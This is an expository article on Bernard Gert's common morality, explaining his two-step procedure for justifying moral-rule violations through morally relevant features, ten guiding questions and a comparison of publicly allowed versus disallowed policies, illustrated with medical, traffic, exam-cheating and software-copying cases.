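# Gert's two-step procedure for justifying violations of moral rules

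## What the procedure decides and where it comes from

Bernard Gert (1934–2011) was an American moral philosopher who taught at Dartmouth College for fifty years and worked mainly on normative and medical ethics. He held that people already share a moral system, which he called common morality. It contains ten general rules, a set of ideals, and a two-step procedure for deciding when someone may break a rule. The first step is to describe the proposed act using only the morally relevant facts. The second is to estimate and compare what would happen if everyone knew that such acts were allowed and what would happen if everyone knew that they were not.

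Suppose a man has a heart attack in the passenger seat of a car at night, ten minutes from the nearest hospital. The driver stops at a red light, sees that the crossing is empty and drives through. She has broken the law, and "Obey the law" is one of Gert's rules, so she needs a justification. In the first step, she leaves out details that could not matter to an outsider judging the act, such as her name or the make of the car. This leaves a driver who goes through a red light, after checking that the way is clear, to get a dying person to treatment when no ambulance could do it sooner. In the second step, she imagines everyone knowing that drivers may do this. Few drivers would be in that position, some patients would live who would otherwise die, and the added risk of collisions would be small. If everyone knew that drivers may not do it, those patients would arrive later and other road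 users would gain very little. The first outcome looks better, so the violation is justified.

A driver who runs the light at the same empty crossing because she is late for dinner may do no harm this time. But if everyone knew that drivers were allowed to ignore a red light whenever they were in a hurry and thought the road was clear, many would do so, some would misjudge, and traffic lights would become much less useful. The comparison is therefore between policies towards a kind of violation, meaning all violations that share the same morally relevant features.

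### Harms, rules and ideals

Gert built the rules on five harms: death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure. He claimed that rational people avoid these unless they have an adequate reason not to. In *Morality versus Slogans* (1989), the printed version of an April 1988 talk, he admitted that he had no argument for this claim and could only clarify it for anyone who disagreed. The first five rules forbid causing the five harms. The glosses below follow *How common morality relates to business and the professions*, a chapter Gert wrote shortly before his 2004 book.

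| Rule | Gert's gloss |
|---|---|
| 1. Do not kill | Covers causing permanent loss of consciousness |
| 2. Do not cause pain | Covers mental pain, such as anxiety |
| 3. Do not disable | Covers physical, mental and volitional abilities |
| 4. Do not deprive of freedom | Covers freedom from being acted upon, and taking away resources or opportunities |
| 5. Do not deprive of pleasure | Covers taking away sources of pleasure |
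| 6. Do not deceive | Covers more than lying |
| 7. Keep your promises | Same as "Do not break your promise" |
| 8. Do not cheat | The model case is breaking the rules of a game |
| 9. Obey the law | Same as "Do not break the law" |
| 10. Do your duty | Covers what one's role in society requires, chiefly one's job |

Rules 6 to 10 are less closely connected with harm. Breaking one of them usually hurts somebody, and harm always follows when people in general stop keeping it. The driver who is late for dinner shows why this matters for the procedure, because nobody could tell what the rule is for by looking only at her empty crossing.

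"Duty" in the tenth rule has its everyday meaning. Philosophers often use the word for whatever a person morally ought to do, but that meaning would make the other nine rules redundant. For Gert, a duty comes from a role or special circumstances, and no role can create a duty to do something morally unacceptable. A getaway driver has no duty to help bank robbers escape, even if they have paid him.

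The procedure applies only to acts that break at least one of the ten moral rules, because other acts need no justification. It therefore doesn't cover much of what people admire or regret in one another, including most failures to help. Gert treated helping as a matter of moral ideals, precepts such as "Prevent death" and "Relieve pain" that morality encourages but does not require people to follow. People can obey all the rules towards everyone all the time, even while asleep, but they cannot relieve everyone's pain or spend all their time relieving pain. For this reason, Gert thought it appropriate to punish serious unjustified violations of the rules but senseless to punish people for neglecting an ideal. Gert (2011), in *The Usefulness of a Comprehensive Systematic Moral Theory*, added that a morality requiring such help would completely take away people's freedom to pursue their own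 projects.

The ideals still matter in the procedure because following one can justify breaking a rule. Someone who has promised to meet a friend at the cinema may break the promise to save a life. The driver with the dying passenger faces the same kind of conflict, between an ideal and the ninth rule.

The reviewer of *Common Morality* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* disputed the line between rules and ideals, comparing Gert with W. D. Ross, the British philosopher who counted helping others among our basic moral duties. The reviewer argued that a person who could help with little or no sacrifice but does nothing fails to do what morality requires, rather than merely falling short of an ideal. Part of an answer appears in a note to the chapter on business and the professions, where Gert recognised duties that arise when someone is in a unique position to spare another person serious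 harm without significant sacrifice. A lone walker who finds a child drowning in a shallow pond would then break the tenth rule by walking on. This answer works less well when ten people are at the pond, since none of them is uniquely placed to help.

### Who makes the comparison

An impartial rational person carries out the second step, and Gert used both adjectives in narrower senses than usual. He defined a rational action as any action that is not irrational. An action is irrational if it harms the agent, or raises the agent's risk of harm, without an adequate reason. According to *Bernard Gert, Common Morality Part II, The Moral Theory*, a set of McMaster University lecture notes on the 2004 book, a reason is a fact about harm reduced or benefit gained, for anybody, and it is adequate if a significant number of otherwise rational people believe that it is. For example, it is irrational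 to cut off one's arm to win a bet of a quarter, but rational to have it amputated to stop bone cancer from spreading.

Two rational people can rank the same harms differently. Gert thought a seriously ill patient could rationally prefer death to intense and permanent pain, or rationally prefer to endure the pain. He also accepted that immoral conduct can be rational, because hurting somebody else need not harm the agent. Rationality alone will not stop a hungry driver from running a red light, so the procedure also requires impartiality.

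Impartiality here concerns violations of moral rules. A person who favours a kind of violation when a friend does it to a stranger must also favour it when a stranger does it to the friend. Following moral ideals does not require this impartiality. A woman whose father died of a heart attack may give all her donations to a heart charity, and Gert saw no moral failing in that. His impartiality also differs from the utilitarian maxim that each person counts for one and nobody for more than one, which concerns how benefits and harms are distributed across a population.

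A kind of violation is *publicly allowed* when people may commit it and everyone knows that they may. This is usually a thought experiment, so no one has to announce anything. It identifies people who would allow themselves an exception only if others didn't know about it, and Gert called acting on such an exception "arrogant". The condition also fits his view of morality as a public system, which everyone subject to it understands and can follow without being irrational. Games are public systems too, but they bind only their players. Morality binds every responsible person, and it has no official, like the umpire in a professional match, to settle disputes.

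The people who make the comparison know the facts of the case. Someone deciding whether to run a red light, for example, may use everything she knows about medicine and traffic. Gert restricted people's beliefs only when he asked whether rational people would endorse common morality as a whole. There he used the "blindfold of justice", which allows only beliefs that all rational people share and so excludes religious and scientific beliefs.

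### Three verdicts, and a separate question of blame

Because no one has the authority to settle disagreements, fully informed people may remain divided, and Gert allowed for this in the procedure's results. All impartial rational persons would publicly allow the violation, none would, or some would and others would not. Hallgarth (2003) called these verdicts "strongly justifiable", "unjustifiable" and "weakly justifiable", respectively, in *Bernard Gert's Theory of Moral Rules and American Professional Military Ethics*, a dissertation that applies the procedure to military cases.

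The 1988 talk gives an example of each, all about causing pain. No rational person would publicly allow hurting people for fun, so that is unjustified. Every rational person would publicly allow causing pain to a patient who consents to treatment that will save her life, so that is strongly justified. If she refuses the life-saving treatment, rational persons disagree about whether to allow it, so going ahead is at most weakly justified. Doctors constantly cause pain, disable people and restrict their freedom, and Gert concluded that the patient's consent is most of what justifies this.

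Summaries of the procedure sometimes omit the middle verdict. The review of *Common Morality* states the test as a single comparison, in which a violation is justified if general knowledge that people may commit it leads to a better outcome than general knowledge that they may not. This is accurate when everyone would agree on which outcome is better, but when they would disagree, two equally informed people can reach opposite decisions without either being mistaken.

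It is less clear how often this happens, and Gert's emphasis shifted. In the 1988 talk he reported that every moral disagreement he had met in seven years on a hospital ethics committee rested on a disagreement about the facts. In 2011 he said that impartial rational people with all the same information will sometimes still disagree about abortion and physician-assisted suicide, but he maintained that the overwhelming majority of moral questions have a single correct answer.

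All three verdicts concern the act. Whether to blame the person who did it is a separate question, though ordinary speech often confuses the two. Justifying a violation means showing that it was permissible, while excusing someone means conceding that the act was wrong but arguing that she deserves little or no blame for it. Suppose somebody spikes a driver's drink and, in her confusion, she goes through a red light. No impartial rational person would want everyone to know that confused drivers may ignore traffic lights, so the violation is unjustified, but few people would blame her. The two-step procedure does not assess her excuse. Gert did limit blame by holding that people who cannot understand what morality requires are not morally responsible, but that is a condition on the person and plays no part in the comparison of policies.

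### Why people need a procedure they already use

Gert argued that people need a moral system to protect them because they are vulnerable, and that the system needs rules because they are fallible. If people were infallible, a statement of morality's purposes would be enough. But people overlook relevant facts, and most tend to favour themselves and their friends. The procedure's two steps match these two failings fairly closely. The first uses a fixed list of ten questions about the act to guard against overlooking facts, and the second guards against favouritism by having people consider what would happen if everyone knew that this kind of violation was allowed.

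Gert did not intend people to apply the procedure mechanically. He called it dangerous to provide a system that people could use that way to reach the correct solution, since some moral problems have no single correct solution. He thought moral intuition was generally reliable for everyday decisions. The explicit procedure is useful when someone has to persuade others or defend a decision against a person who rejects it.

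Gert credited everyone with a procedure that hardly anyone could describe. He defended this in the 1988 talk by comparing morality to grammar and the philosopher's job to the grammarian's. High-school students speak grammatically and understand what others say, though few could write down the grammar they use. Gert therefore invited his listeners to test his account by checking whether it produced the judgments they already made.

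The comparison with grammar explains how people can use a system without being able to state it, and it also makes the theory testable. If Gert has described what people do, their judgments should follow the features he lists and should be affected by imagining that everyone knows this kind of violation is allowed. Agreement on easy cases is weak support, because nearly any moral theory condemns hurting people for fun. Describing a practice is also in some tension with improving it. Grammarians do not usually tell fluent speakers which sentences to prefer, whereas Gert wanted people to use his description on new and controversial problems, where their existing judgments conflict or give no answer.

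### How the wording changed

Gert published "Justifying Violence" in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 1969. Konrad, in *Czy przemoc jest mitem?* ("Is Violence a Myth?"), cites the article for some of the problems that arise in any attempt to justify violence. Gert first stated the theory in full in *The Moral Rules* (1970). Bond (1973), in a critical notice also titled *The Moral Rules*, called the book original and important. Bond doubted that anyone who had weighed its arguments, even if not convinced by all of them, could go on doing ethics in quite the same way.

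Gert greatly revised the book in 1975 and again in 1988, when it became *Morality: A New Justification of the Moral Rules*. He was already using the word "allow" in his April 1988 talk. Anyone who breaks a rule, he said, must be willing to publicly allow everyone else to break it in similar circumstances, but impartiality does not require the person to will that everyone break it. A person can think that drivers with dying passengers may go through red lights and still hope that most of them will call an ambulance.

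The talk contains a single test of willingness, without the two numbered steps or the list of questions. Gert (1998), *Morality: Its Nature and Justification*, has a chapter on justifying violations and explains that the moral system always offers a range of acceptable options but does not always single one out. The chapter on business and the professions sets out both steps in full, with the ten questions. Gert (2004), *Common Morality*, a short version for readers without a background in philosophy, presents the two-step procedure as one of the three main parts of common morality. The publisher called both the 1998 book and Gert (2005), *Morality*, the final revision.

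In the 2011 article, Gert replaced the word "publicly" with its meaning. One must be willing for everyone to know that people may commit any violation with the same morally relevant features. He also explained how to find out whether one is willing, which he had not done in the 1988 talk. One estimates the consequences of everyone knowing that they may commit such violations and of everyone knowing that they may not, and regards the alternative with the better consequences as best.

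## First step: describing the violation by its morally relevant features

The first step applies only if someone has broken a moral rule. The driver with the dying passenger clearly broke the law, and she may have broken other rules. The rules against killing, causing pain and disabling also cover acts that make those harms significantly more likely, so on a busier road she would have had more than one violation to justify.

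It is not obvious whether a woman who dyes her grey hair brown, so that people think it is naturally brown, breaks the rule "Do not deceive". Nor is it obvious whether a doctor breaks the rule "Do not kill" by switching off a ventilator when a patient who cannot breathe without it asks him to. Gert accepted that informed, impartial and rational people can disagree about whether an act counts as deceiving or killing. He suggested estimating what would happen if people publicly adopted each interpretation of the rule. If everyone agrees that one interpretation would have better consequences than any other, people should adopt that one.

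Ordinary hair dyeing fairly clearly should not count as deception. If it did, millions of people would need a justification for something that hardly ever misleads anyone about a matter they rely on. A man who dyes his hair so that a witness will fail to pick him out of a police line-up is different, because the witness relies on his appearance. An interpretation that covers his case but not ordinary hair dyeing protects the people who need protecting without requiring a justification from everyone else who dyes their hair.

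The ventilator case is harder. On the standard view, a doctor who turns off the ventilator lets the patient die of the underlying illness. Critics answer that the patient would have gone on living if the machine had stayed on, so in an everyday sense the doctor caused the death. Stumpf and Rogalski (2021), in *Getting Real About Killing and Allowing to Die*, explain that this dispute matters so much because the medical community accepts withdrawing life-sustaining treatment. If killing and allowing to die do not differ morally, consistency requires accepting voluntary euthanasia by lethal injection too.

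On Gert's approach, people would compare two public understandings of the rule. If everyone understood switching off the ventilator as killing, some doctors would refuse to do it, and some patients would turn down a ventilator that might have saved them, for fear of never getting off it. If everyone understood it as not killing, patients could try the machine and then stop, though some people might worry that doctors would be too quick to accept a request made in despair. Many people would prefer to let patients stop, but someone who ranks an early death as far worse than a long dependence on machines might not. If switching off the ventilator does count as killing, the doctor needs a justification, which the patient's request may provide.

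Some of these disagreements cannot be resolved. Gert traced them to differences over who the rules protect, how bad the various harms are, and how people would behave. Someone who thinks the rules protect embryos sees a killing where another person sees no violation, so the two have no agreed violation to describe. The method may also require people to compare public policies, which is part of the second step, before they can start the first, so Gert's two steps are not fully separate.

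### Which facts belong in the description

In the 1998 book, Gert defined a morally relevant feature as one that, if changed, could affect whether some impartial rational person would publicly allow the violation. To apply this test, a person changes one fact about the case, holds the rest fixed, and asks whether anybody's willingness to allow the violation could change. Almost everyone would think differently about what the driver did if her passenger had been drunk instead of dying, but nobody would if her car had been blue instead of red.

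The words "could" and "some" set a low threshold. A fact is relevant if it could turn a unanimous verdict into a divided one, even if it would not reverse the verdict. A fact may also matter only in combination with others. In Hallgarth's example, there are two similar patients, one of whom has diabetes. The diabetes may determine whether a doctor is allowed to give that patient a certain drug, but it is irrelevant to whether he may lie to the patient about the hospital's finances.

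Gert wrote in 2011 that the description of a violation should contain all of its morally relevant features and nothing else. This excludes names and the fact that the victim is a friend or that the agent is oneself. If "my friend" could appear in the description, someone could favour lying on behalf of friends but not strangers, and claim that these are different kinds of violation. The description does include duties that come with a relationship. For example, it includes a mother's responsibility for her child as a parent, but not her affection for the child.

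Gert also wanted people to keep religious and cultural considerations apart from moral ones. The religious beliefs of the person judging the act cannot be relevant, but those of the person harmed can be, since they affect what she wants and what would hurt her. Hallgarth gave the example of a family choosing a nursing home for an elderly parent, who might consider whether non-union labour built it. He classed this as morally irrelevant. A committed trade unionist who disagreed would have to show, by Gert's test, that it could change an impartial rational person's mind about the violation.

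### The ten questions

Gert's ten questions remind people of facts they might overlook. In the chapter on business and the professions, he counted two violations as the same kind if all ten questions have the same answers for both. Pairs of cases that differ in only one answer, or as close to that as possible, show why each question is on the list.

1. Which rule does the act break? A man needs £20 for a taxi to take an injured stranger to hospital and has no other way to get it. In one version he spends money that he had promised to repay to a friend that evening. In another he wins it from the same friend by cheating at cards. He will return it tomorrow either way, so the friend is £20 short for one night. Most people would be content for everyone to know that a debtor may pay a day late for such a reason. Fewer would want everyone to know that players may cheat for a good cause, because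 nobody could then trust a card game. The gap is much wider between breaking a promise and killing, which needs far stronger reasons.

2. Which harms does the act cause, avoid and prevent? To avoid a harm, in Gert's sense, is not to cause it. To prevent one is to stop it from coming about in some other way. A driver who goes through an empty red light with a heart-attack patient prevents a likely death. If her passenger has a sprained ankle, she runs the same risk to spare him ten minutes of pain, and few people would want everyone to know that drivers may do that. Hallgarth took the answer to include how severe the harms are, how probable they are and who suffers them. He compared it with Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasures and pains, except that Bentham counted benefits in the same sum.

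3. What does the person harmed believe and want? Hallgarth imagined two people with equally severe burns, who face many painful operations and will end up similarly disabled. One wants to live and the other would rather die than go through the treatment. Many people would publicly allow doctors to leave the second patient untreated, but not the first. If the burns were minor and recovery likely, the wish to die might be irrational, and the doctors would have less reason to act on it. Beliefs can matter separately from wishes. Two patients may both want surgery for the same aneurysm, but if one is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses blood transfusions, the operation is more dangerous for him.

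4. Does one of the people have a special duty towards the other? A government takes part of a woman's income without her consent and spends it on police and roads. A rich and powerful neighbour forces her to hand over the same amount and spends it on the same things. Impartial people accept taxation, but hardly anyone would accept a rule under which private citizens could levy it. In Hallgarth's fuller wording, the question is whether the relationship gives someone a duty to break rules towards another person regardless of consent. Parents have such duties towards their children, and strangers do not.

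5. Which goods does the act produce? A father keeps his daughter indoors for an hour to practise the piano. Another father keeps his daughter indoors for an hour to stare at a wall. Both girls lose the same freedom and neither father prevents any harm, but only the piano practice gives a child something in return. Goods of this sort usually justify violations only by governments, parents, teachers and others with a similar role. A passer-by may not lock up somebody else's child to improve her scales.

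6. Does the act prevent someone from breaking a rule without an adequate justification? An undercover officer lies her way into a gang that sells illegal drugs. Suppose she tells the same lies to get inside a company that sells cigarettes lawfully and does as much damage to its customers' health. People who would publicly allow the deception of the gang might well refuse to allow it against the company, since everyone who ran a lawful business would then have to wonder which employees were police.

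7. Does the act punish someone for breaking a rule? A mother keeps her teenage son at home for a week because he ignored his curfew. If he had come home on time, the same week at home would be arbitrary. Gert included punishment for violations that were only weakly justified. Hallgarth explained why with speeding fines. If a government could fine only those who broke laws that every impartial person supported, it could fine almost nobody.

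8. Is there a morally better alternative? An army bombs a bridge that the enemy needs, at midday, while civilians are crossing it. If this is the only chance to destroy the bridge, some impartial people may allow the attack. If the army could just as easily wait until the middle of the night, when hardly anyone uses the bridge, the same bombing with the same deaths becomes much harder to justify.

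9. Does the agent break the rule intentionally, or only knowingly? Two air crews bomb the same munitions works, and ten people in the next street die. One crew wanted to destroy the works and knew that the people nearby would probably die. The other crew chose that target in order to kill those ten people and frighten the rest of the city. Hallgarth connected this question with the principle of double effect, on which it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect that it would be wrong to aim at. He counted a harm as unintended if the agent would have avoided it given the chance. That seems too generous, because the crew that bombs civilians to spread fear might also prefer to win the war without killing them. It is better to ask whether the harm is part of how the act achieves its purpose.

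10. Is this an emergency that people are unlikely to plan for? After a train crash, a doctor with too little equipment treats the passengers who are most likely to survive and leaves a badly injured man until later. This is triage. Suppose that a doctor on an ordinary ward passes over a patient with the same poor prognosis. Public knowledge of triage after disasters does not change how people behave or make them much more anxious, because nobody expects to be in a train crash. But if everyone knew that hospitals routinely put aside patients with poor prospects, seriously ill people would be frightened and might stay away.

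In practice, the answers to several of Gert's questions about a violation usually change together. Killing someone instead of breaking a promise changes both the rule violated and the harm caused, and parents differ from strangers in both their knowledge and their duties. Gert complained that utilitarianism, which judges acts by how much good and harm they produce, seems to recognise only the consequences of the violation and its alternatives. He said it leaves out the relationship between the people involved, the victim's beliefs and desires, the agent's intention and whether there is an emergency.

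### How Gert compiled the list

Gert compiled the ten questions by noting which kinds of facts change the decisions and judgments of impartial rational people, rather than deriving them from a principle. In an early article he hoped for a complete list. People would then no longer need to say "other things being equal" in moral arguments, because everyone could check what the other things were. He later treated the list as a guide and left it open. He wrote in 1992 that people working in applied and professional ethics were the most likely to discover new features.

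The question about emergencies is an example. It was not on Gert's 1992 list and first appeared in 1998. In March 2003, he told Hallgarth by email that his experience on hospital ethics committees had prompted him to add it, to take account of situations such as triage. Under the 1992 list, the violations in the train crash and the ordinary ward would count as one kind if the patients, the harms, the doctors' duties and everything else on the list were the same. An impartial person would then have to allow both or neither, but most people want to allow only one. Gert decided that the list was incomplete, rather than that their judgment was inconsistent.

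The list of questions could prove incomplete again. In 1998 Gert said only that the answers seemed to him to include all the important morally relevant features. If there is an eleventh feature, two violations can have the same ten answers and still deserve different verdicts. It is therefore safer to define a kind of violation by the test of relevance, and to use the ten questions as the best available guide to which features pass it.

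Gert did not expect people to work through every question each time. He remarked that the question about punishment never arises in medical decisions. Hallgarth, who was interested in military ethics, wanted something closer to a checklist, which trainees could use until good judgment became a habit. He accepted that a checklist has limits. Firefighters at a burning building decide in seconds while the relevant features change, so they have to rely on what they practised beforehand.

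### Whether the test is circular

Gert defined a relevant feature by its effect on people's judgments and then offered such features as a guide to making those judgments. This looks circular, because someone who has not yet decided whether to allow a particular lie cannot identify the relevant facts by asking which ones would change her decision.

Arras (2009), in *The hedgehog and the Borg*, similarly complained that Gert tended to find in common morality what Gert himself had put there. Arras, a philosopher at the University of Virginia, thought that a description of everyone's morality needed some anthropological evidence, but found only phrases such as "Everyone agrees that" in Gert's work. He considered Gert's list of morally relevant features a more or less plausible part of any common morality, but directed the charge of stipulation at other parts of the theory, including the second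 step.

The circle is less damaging if people learn which facts matter from one set of cases and apply that knowledge to another. Almost everyone is confident that a surgeon may operate on a patient who consents but not on a competent patient who refuses. From such cases they learn that consent matters. When they later meet an unfamiliar problem, such as whether a laboratory may use tissue left over from old operations, they know to find out what the donors agreed to, even though they have no opinion yet on whether the laboratory may use it.

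Philosophers call a fuller version of this method reflective equilibrium, following John Rawls. As Arras explained it, people begin with the moral judgments they are most confident about and look for principles that fit them. They may then use a well-supported principle to reject a weaker judgment, or revise the principle if it conflicts with a judgment they cannot give up. Brophy (2009), in *Moral Intuitions in Reflective Equilibrium*, compared the starting judgments to scientific data, which can also be mistaken. He argued that people can check these judgments without circularity by asking what caused them. Strong emotion, for instance, sometimes distorts a judgment. A nurse who condemns a colleague's lie while she is furious with him should be wary of treating her reaction as evidence about which lies are acceptable.

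Triage suggests another check. When people's verdict changes because there is an emergency, they can explain the change by predicting how patients would react if they knew about the practice. This prediction could turn out to be wrong. If it is right, it supports treating the emergency as morally relevant, independently of the verdict. The same kind of argument works for punishment and special duties, but it is less convincing for intention, because other people often cannot tell whether someone meant to cause a harm or only foresaw it.

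This defence of the list is a problem for Gert because reflective equilibrium allows people to revise any of their judgments, whereas he claimed to describe a morality that people already share. Adding a question to the list is consistent with that claim, since a grammarian can improve a grammar without changing the language, but telling people to abandon a confident judgment because it doesn't fit the list would contradict it. The defence also doesn't provide the evidence Arras requested. If the judgments behind the list came mainly from Gert and the people he worked with, the list might describe how American hospital ethicists think and miss something that matters elsewhere.

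The list also contains a smaller circularity, because deciding whether an alternative is morally better, or whether an earlier violation was unjustified, already requires a moral judgment. This is a minor problem for punishment, where the judgment is about a different act. The mother can decide whether her son was wrong to ignore his curfew before she considers keeping him at home. Alternatives are also easy to judge if one of them breaks no rule. When every option breaks a rule, each is an alternative to the others, so nobody can fully describe one without judging the rest. The practical solution is to describe them all without ranking them and leave the ranking to the second step.

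### How much detail to include

*Bernard Gert's 'Morality' and Its Application to Computer Ethics* (2002) defends Gert's claim that illegally copying software for a friend is immoral. Suppose Ana copies a £60 drawing program for Ben, who would enjoy it but cannot afford it. Her act can be described in many ways, and the result of the second step depends on which description is used.

| Description | What it covers | What follows if everyone knows it is allowed |
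|---|---|---|
| Breaking the law to help someone | Ana's copying, the drive to the hospital, robbing a bank for a poor relative | Good results in some cases and terrible ones in others |
| Illegally copying a program, without its maker's consent, for someone who would enjoy it, when this prevents no serious harm and free programs exist | A great deal of everyday copying | Many people copy, and makers of software lose income |
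| Copying this program for Ben on a wet Tuesday in March | One act | Almost nothing |

The first description is too broad because it groups Ana with the driver with the dying passenger, although the harm the driver prevents could change someone's verdict. The third is too narrow. Ben's name and the weather could not change an impartial person's verdict, so they must be removed, along with the friendship. Kant's test of whether one could will one's maxim as a universal law has a similar problem when the maxim contains such details, but Gert at least has a reason for removing them.

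Ana might add that Ben would never have bought the program, so the maker loses no sale. This fact about harm could change somebody's mind, so it is morally relevant and belongs in the description. But it does not settle the matter in her favour, because if everyone knew that people may copy programs they would not have bought, many would sincerely decide that they would not have bought the one they wanted. The driver who is late for dinner has the same problem when she says that the crossing was empty.

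The ten questions also leave open how exact the answers should be. Someone could describe the harm to the maker as a loss of money, a loss of about £60, or a loss of £60 to a company with two million customers. Changing the price by a penny would not change anyone's verdict, and neither would changing it by another penny, but changing it from £60 to £60,000 might. Gert's test therefore shows that the size of the loss matters, but it doesn't provide cutoffs. A person or language model extracting the features from a written case has to choose a range.

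The description can't be too detailed, because Gert requires that everyone can understand morality. He held that it must be possible to describe even a complicated situation so that everyone can see what is involved and decide responsibly. A description that only a software economist could apply would fail, since the second step concerns what people in general would do if they knew the violation was allowed. Within that limit, Ana can compare a slightly broader description with a slightly narrower one. If both lead to the same verdict, she can use either. If not, the detail that separates them is relevant and she has to include it.

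Two people with the same information may still describe a violation differently. Gert acknowledged that they can disagree about whether a situation is an emergency. If a hospital has one free bed for three patients on a January night, the doctor on duty might consider it an emergency, while the manager who decided how many beds to keep open might consider it normal for the time of year.

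## Second step: comparing what follows if everyone knows the violation is allowed or not allowed

Once people have agreed on a description, they know which acts count as the same kind of violation, K. The second step is to imagine two worlds that start out alike, except that in world A everyone knows that K is allowed and in world N everyone knows that it is not. Any later differences between the worlds come from this knowledge and what people do as a result. Each person estimates the harms and benefits in both worlds and then ranks the worlds. Gert held that an impartial rational person would not favour everyone knowing that K is allowed if world A would be worse than world N.

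Neither world needs to match the present one, in which people may disagree about K or may never have thought about it. K would still occur in world N, because some people break rules that everyone knows, though others could blame or punish them for it. Comparing a world full of K with a world free of it therefore exaggerates the difference.

### What the estimate includes

Gert gave no set method for the estimate, but four effects matter in most cases. The table shows how they apply to Ana, who copied the drawing program for Ben.

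| Effect | What to estimate | Copying a program for a friend |
|---|---|---|
| More violations | How many more people would do K in world A than in world N | People who now hold back would copy for their friends |
| Mistakes | How many people would wrongly think that their own act was K | Some would copy for friends who could have paid |
| Precautions | What others would do to protect themselves | Makers would add online checks, which also inconvenience paying customers |
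| Trust and anxiety | What people could no longer rely on, and what they would fear | A small firm could not count on its sales and might never write the program |

The estimate should also include benefits, since more people would have a program they enjoy. Only differences between the worlds count. If a thousand people would copy the program in both worlds, their copying is no reason to prefer either one.

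Mistakes matter because allowing a kind of violation will also lead some people to commit violations they mistake for that kind. If drivers may go through red lights when a passenger is dying, some will also do so when they wrongly believe a passenger is dying.

If people know that a kind of violation is allowed, they may take precautions that remove the benefit that made it attractive. Suppose a surgeon tells a frightened patient that his operation is routine, although one patient in twenty dies of it, because she thinks he will recover faster if he is calm. If everyone knew that surgeons were allowed to do this, patients would stop believing such reassurance, even when their operations really were routine. The lie would then no longer calm them.

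### Allowing K, everyone doing K, and doing K once

Knowing that everyone may break a rule is different from everyone breaking it. In 2011 Gert complained that Kant, and later the British philosopher R. M. Hare, had missed this difference. They required anyone who breaks a rule to favour everyone breaking it in the same circumstances. Gert thought this requirement far too strong.

Suppose a nurse leaves in the middle of her shift, neglecting her duty, because an ambulance has taken her son to another hospital. If every nurse in that position left during a flu epidemic, some wards would be dangerously short of staff. But if everyone knew that nurses in that position were allowed to leave, some would stay anyway, others would find a colleague to cover for them, and managers would keep more staff on call. The results could be better than if everyone knew that leaving was not allowed, even though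 it would be bad if all of these nurses left.

Letting everyone know that a violation is allowed can also do more harm than everyone committing it in secret. A doctor reads her neighbour's medical records out of curiosity and never mentions them to anyone. Patients would notice nothing if every doctor secretly did this, but if everyone knew that doctors were allowed to, patients would keep embarrassing symptoms to themselves and some illnesses would go untreated, even if no doctor ever looked.

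The comparison also differs from judging a single act by its results, as act utilitarians do. In a lecture quoted by neomac, a contributor to an online philosophy forum, Gert asked his audience to imagine everyone doing whatever they thought best, without caring whether they were deceiving, cheating or breaking promises. He predicted disaster, because people are fallible and biased. This is a good reason not to teach people to decide that way, but it doesn't show that a particular act with good results is wrong, since one person's cheating doesn't cause everyone else to cheat.

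### The student who cheats

Suppose a student copies answers on a medical school entrance exam and nobody finds out. She takes the last place and, as she predicted, becomes a better doctor than the applicant who would otherwise have had it. Judged only by its results, her act looks good, because hundreds of patients get better care and only one person loses a place.

An applicant who cheats on a medical school entrance exam breaks the rule against cheating and deprives another applicant of an opportunity. In the first step, she might describe her act as undetected cheating by someone who will do the job better than the person she displaces. But people can act only on what they believe, so in world A, where everyone knows the violation is allowed, anyone who thinks she would be the better doctor and won't be caught will feel free to cheat. Many of these people would be wrong, because most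 applicants presumably think they would be good doctors and know very little about the people they would displace.

In world A, honest applicants would feel pressure to cheat to avoid losing their places. Examiners would search candidates and rely more on interviews, and patients would have less reason to trust a medical degree. The student would not get what she wanted, because a high mark would no longer set her apart. In world N, medical schools turn away some people who would have been excellent doctors, but many of them can apply again. It is hard to see how an informed and impartial person could prefer world A, so the cheating is unjustified.

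It makes no difference that nobody finds out about her. In world A everyone knows that cheating like hers is allowed, and the exam would become worthless even if nobody knew who had cheated. In the real world, her cheating leaves the exam as useful as before only because nearly all the other applicants believe that they may not do the same.

### Taking organs from prisoners

Hallgarth thought requiring publicity rules out some violations that seem at first to produce better consequences. His example, mentioned only in passing, was using prisoners in maximum-security penitentiaries as forced organ donors.

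Suppose prison doctors secretly kill a man who is serving a life sentence and has no family. They record the death as a heart attack and use his organs to save five patients. In world A, everyone knows that doctors may do this. Prisoners would live in terror, avoid the prison doctor and have little to lose by attacking the guards. Suspects would fight harder to avoid arrest. People outside prison would have reason to fear too, because courts sometimes convict innocent people. Officials who wanted more organs would also have a reason to seek more convictions.

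These costs are serious, but it isn't obvious that they outweigh the lives saved. They are less severe than the costs of letting surgeons kill healthy people who come in for a check-up. If everyone knew that surgeons could do that, people would stay away from hospitals, and deaths from untreated illness could easily exceed the lives saved by transplants. But most people don't expect to enter a maximum-security prison, so a law-abiding majority might decide that world A was better for them. Publicity gives people weaker protection when only a small and unpopular group has reason to be afraid.

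Much of the case against taking the organs therefore depends on impartiality. Someone who favours taking them must also favour it when the prisoner is her son, or when she is the prisoner and was wrongly convicted. She also has to consider morally better alternatives, such as making it easier for people to donate organs after death. Most impartial people would then surely prefer world N. But Gert let impartial people rank harms differently, and the second step alone does not prevent someone from deciding that five deaths are worse than one death and a prison full of frightened people. If even one fully informed impartial rational person decided this, the killing would be weakly justified.

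A milder policy is even harder to rule out. Suppose the state took one kidney, under anaesthetic, from each person convicted of murder. Almost all the prisoners would survive, and everyone would know from the law who was at risk. Some people might publicly allow this as part of the punishment, while others would never give a government that much power over anyone's body. Hallgarth's phrase covers both policies, and the comparison does not rule out either as easily as he suggested.

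### Why the permission has to be public

Gert thought slogans such as the Golden Rule, "Do unto others as you would have them do unto you", were valuable mainly for persuading people to be impartial when they are considering breaking a moral rule, but were often misleading. A judge who followed the Golden Rule literally might refuse to sentence a burglar because she would not want to go to prison herself. She avoids this problem if she instead asks whether she is willing for everyone to know that judges may imprison burglars.

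Leaving names out of the description is not enough to make people impartial. The student can sincerely say that anyone in her position may cheat, and she loses nothing by this as long as few others think of doing it. If the permission has to be public, she must accept that her rivals know about it too. Hallgarth described the publicity condition as a guard against people who take advantage of what others don't know. He compared the second step to parents asking their children what would happen if everyone knew they were allowed to do this.

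People also need to know what morality allows because others hold them responsible for following it. Hallgarth pointed out that if only experts, such as philosophers, had moral knowledge, only they would be accountable for what they did. It would be unfair to condemn a student for misjudging when she may break a promise if a better-informed group had hidden the real exceptions from her.

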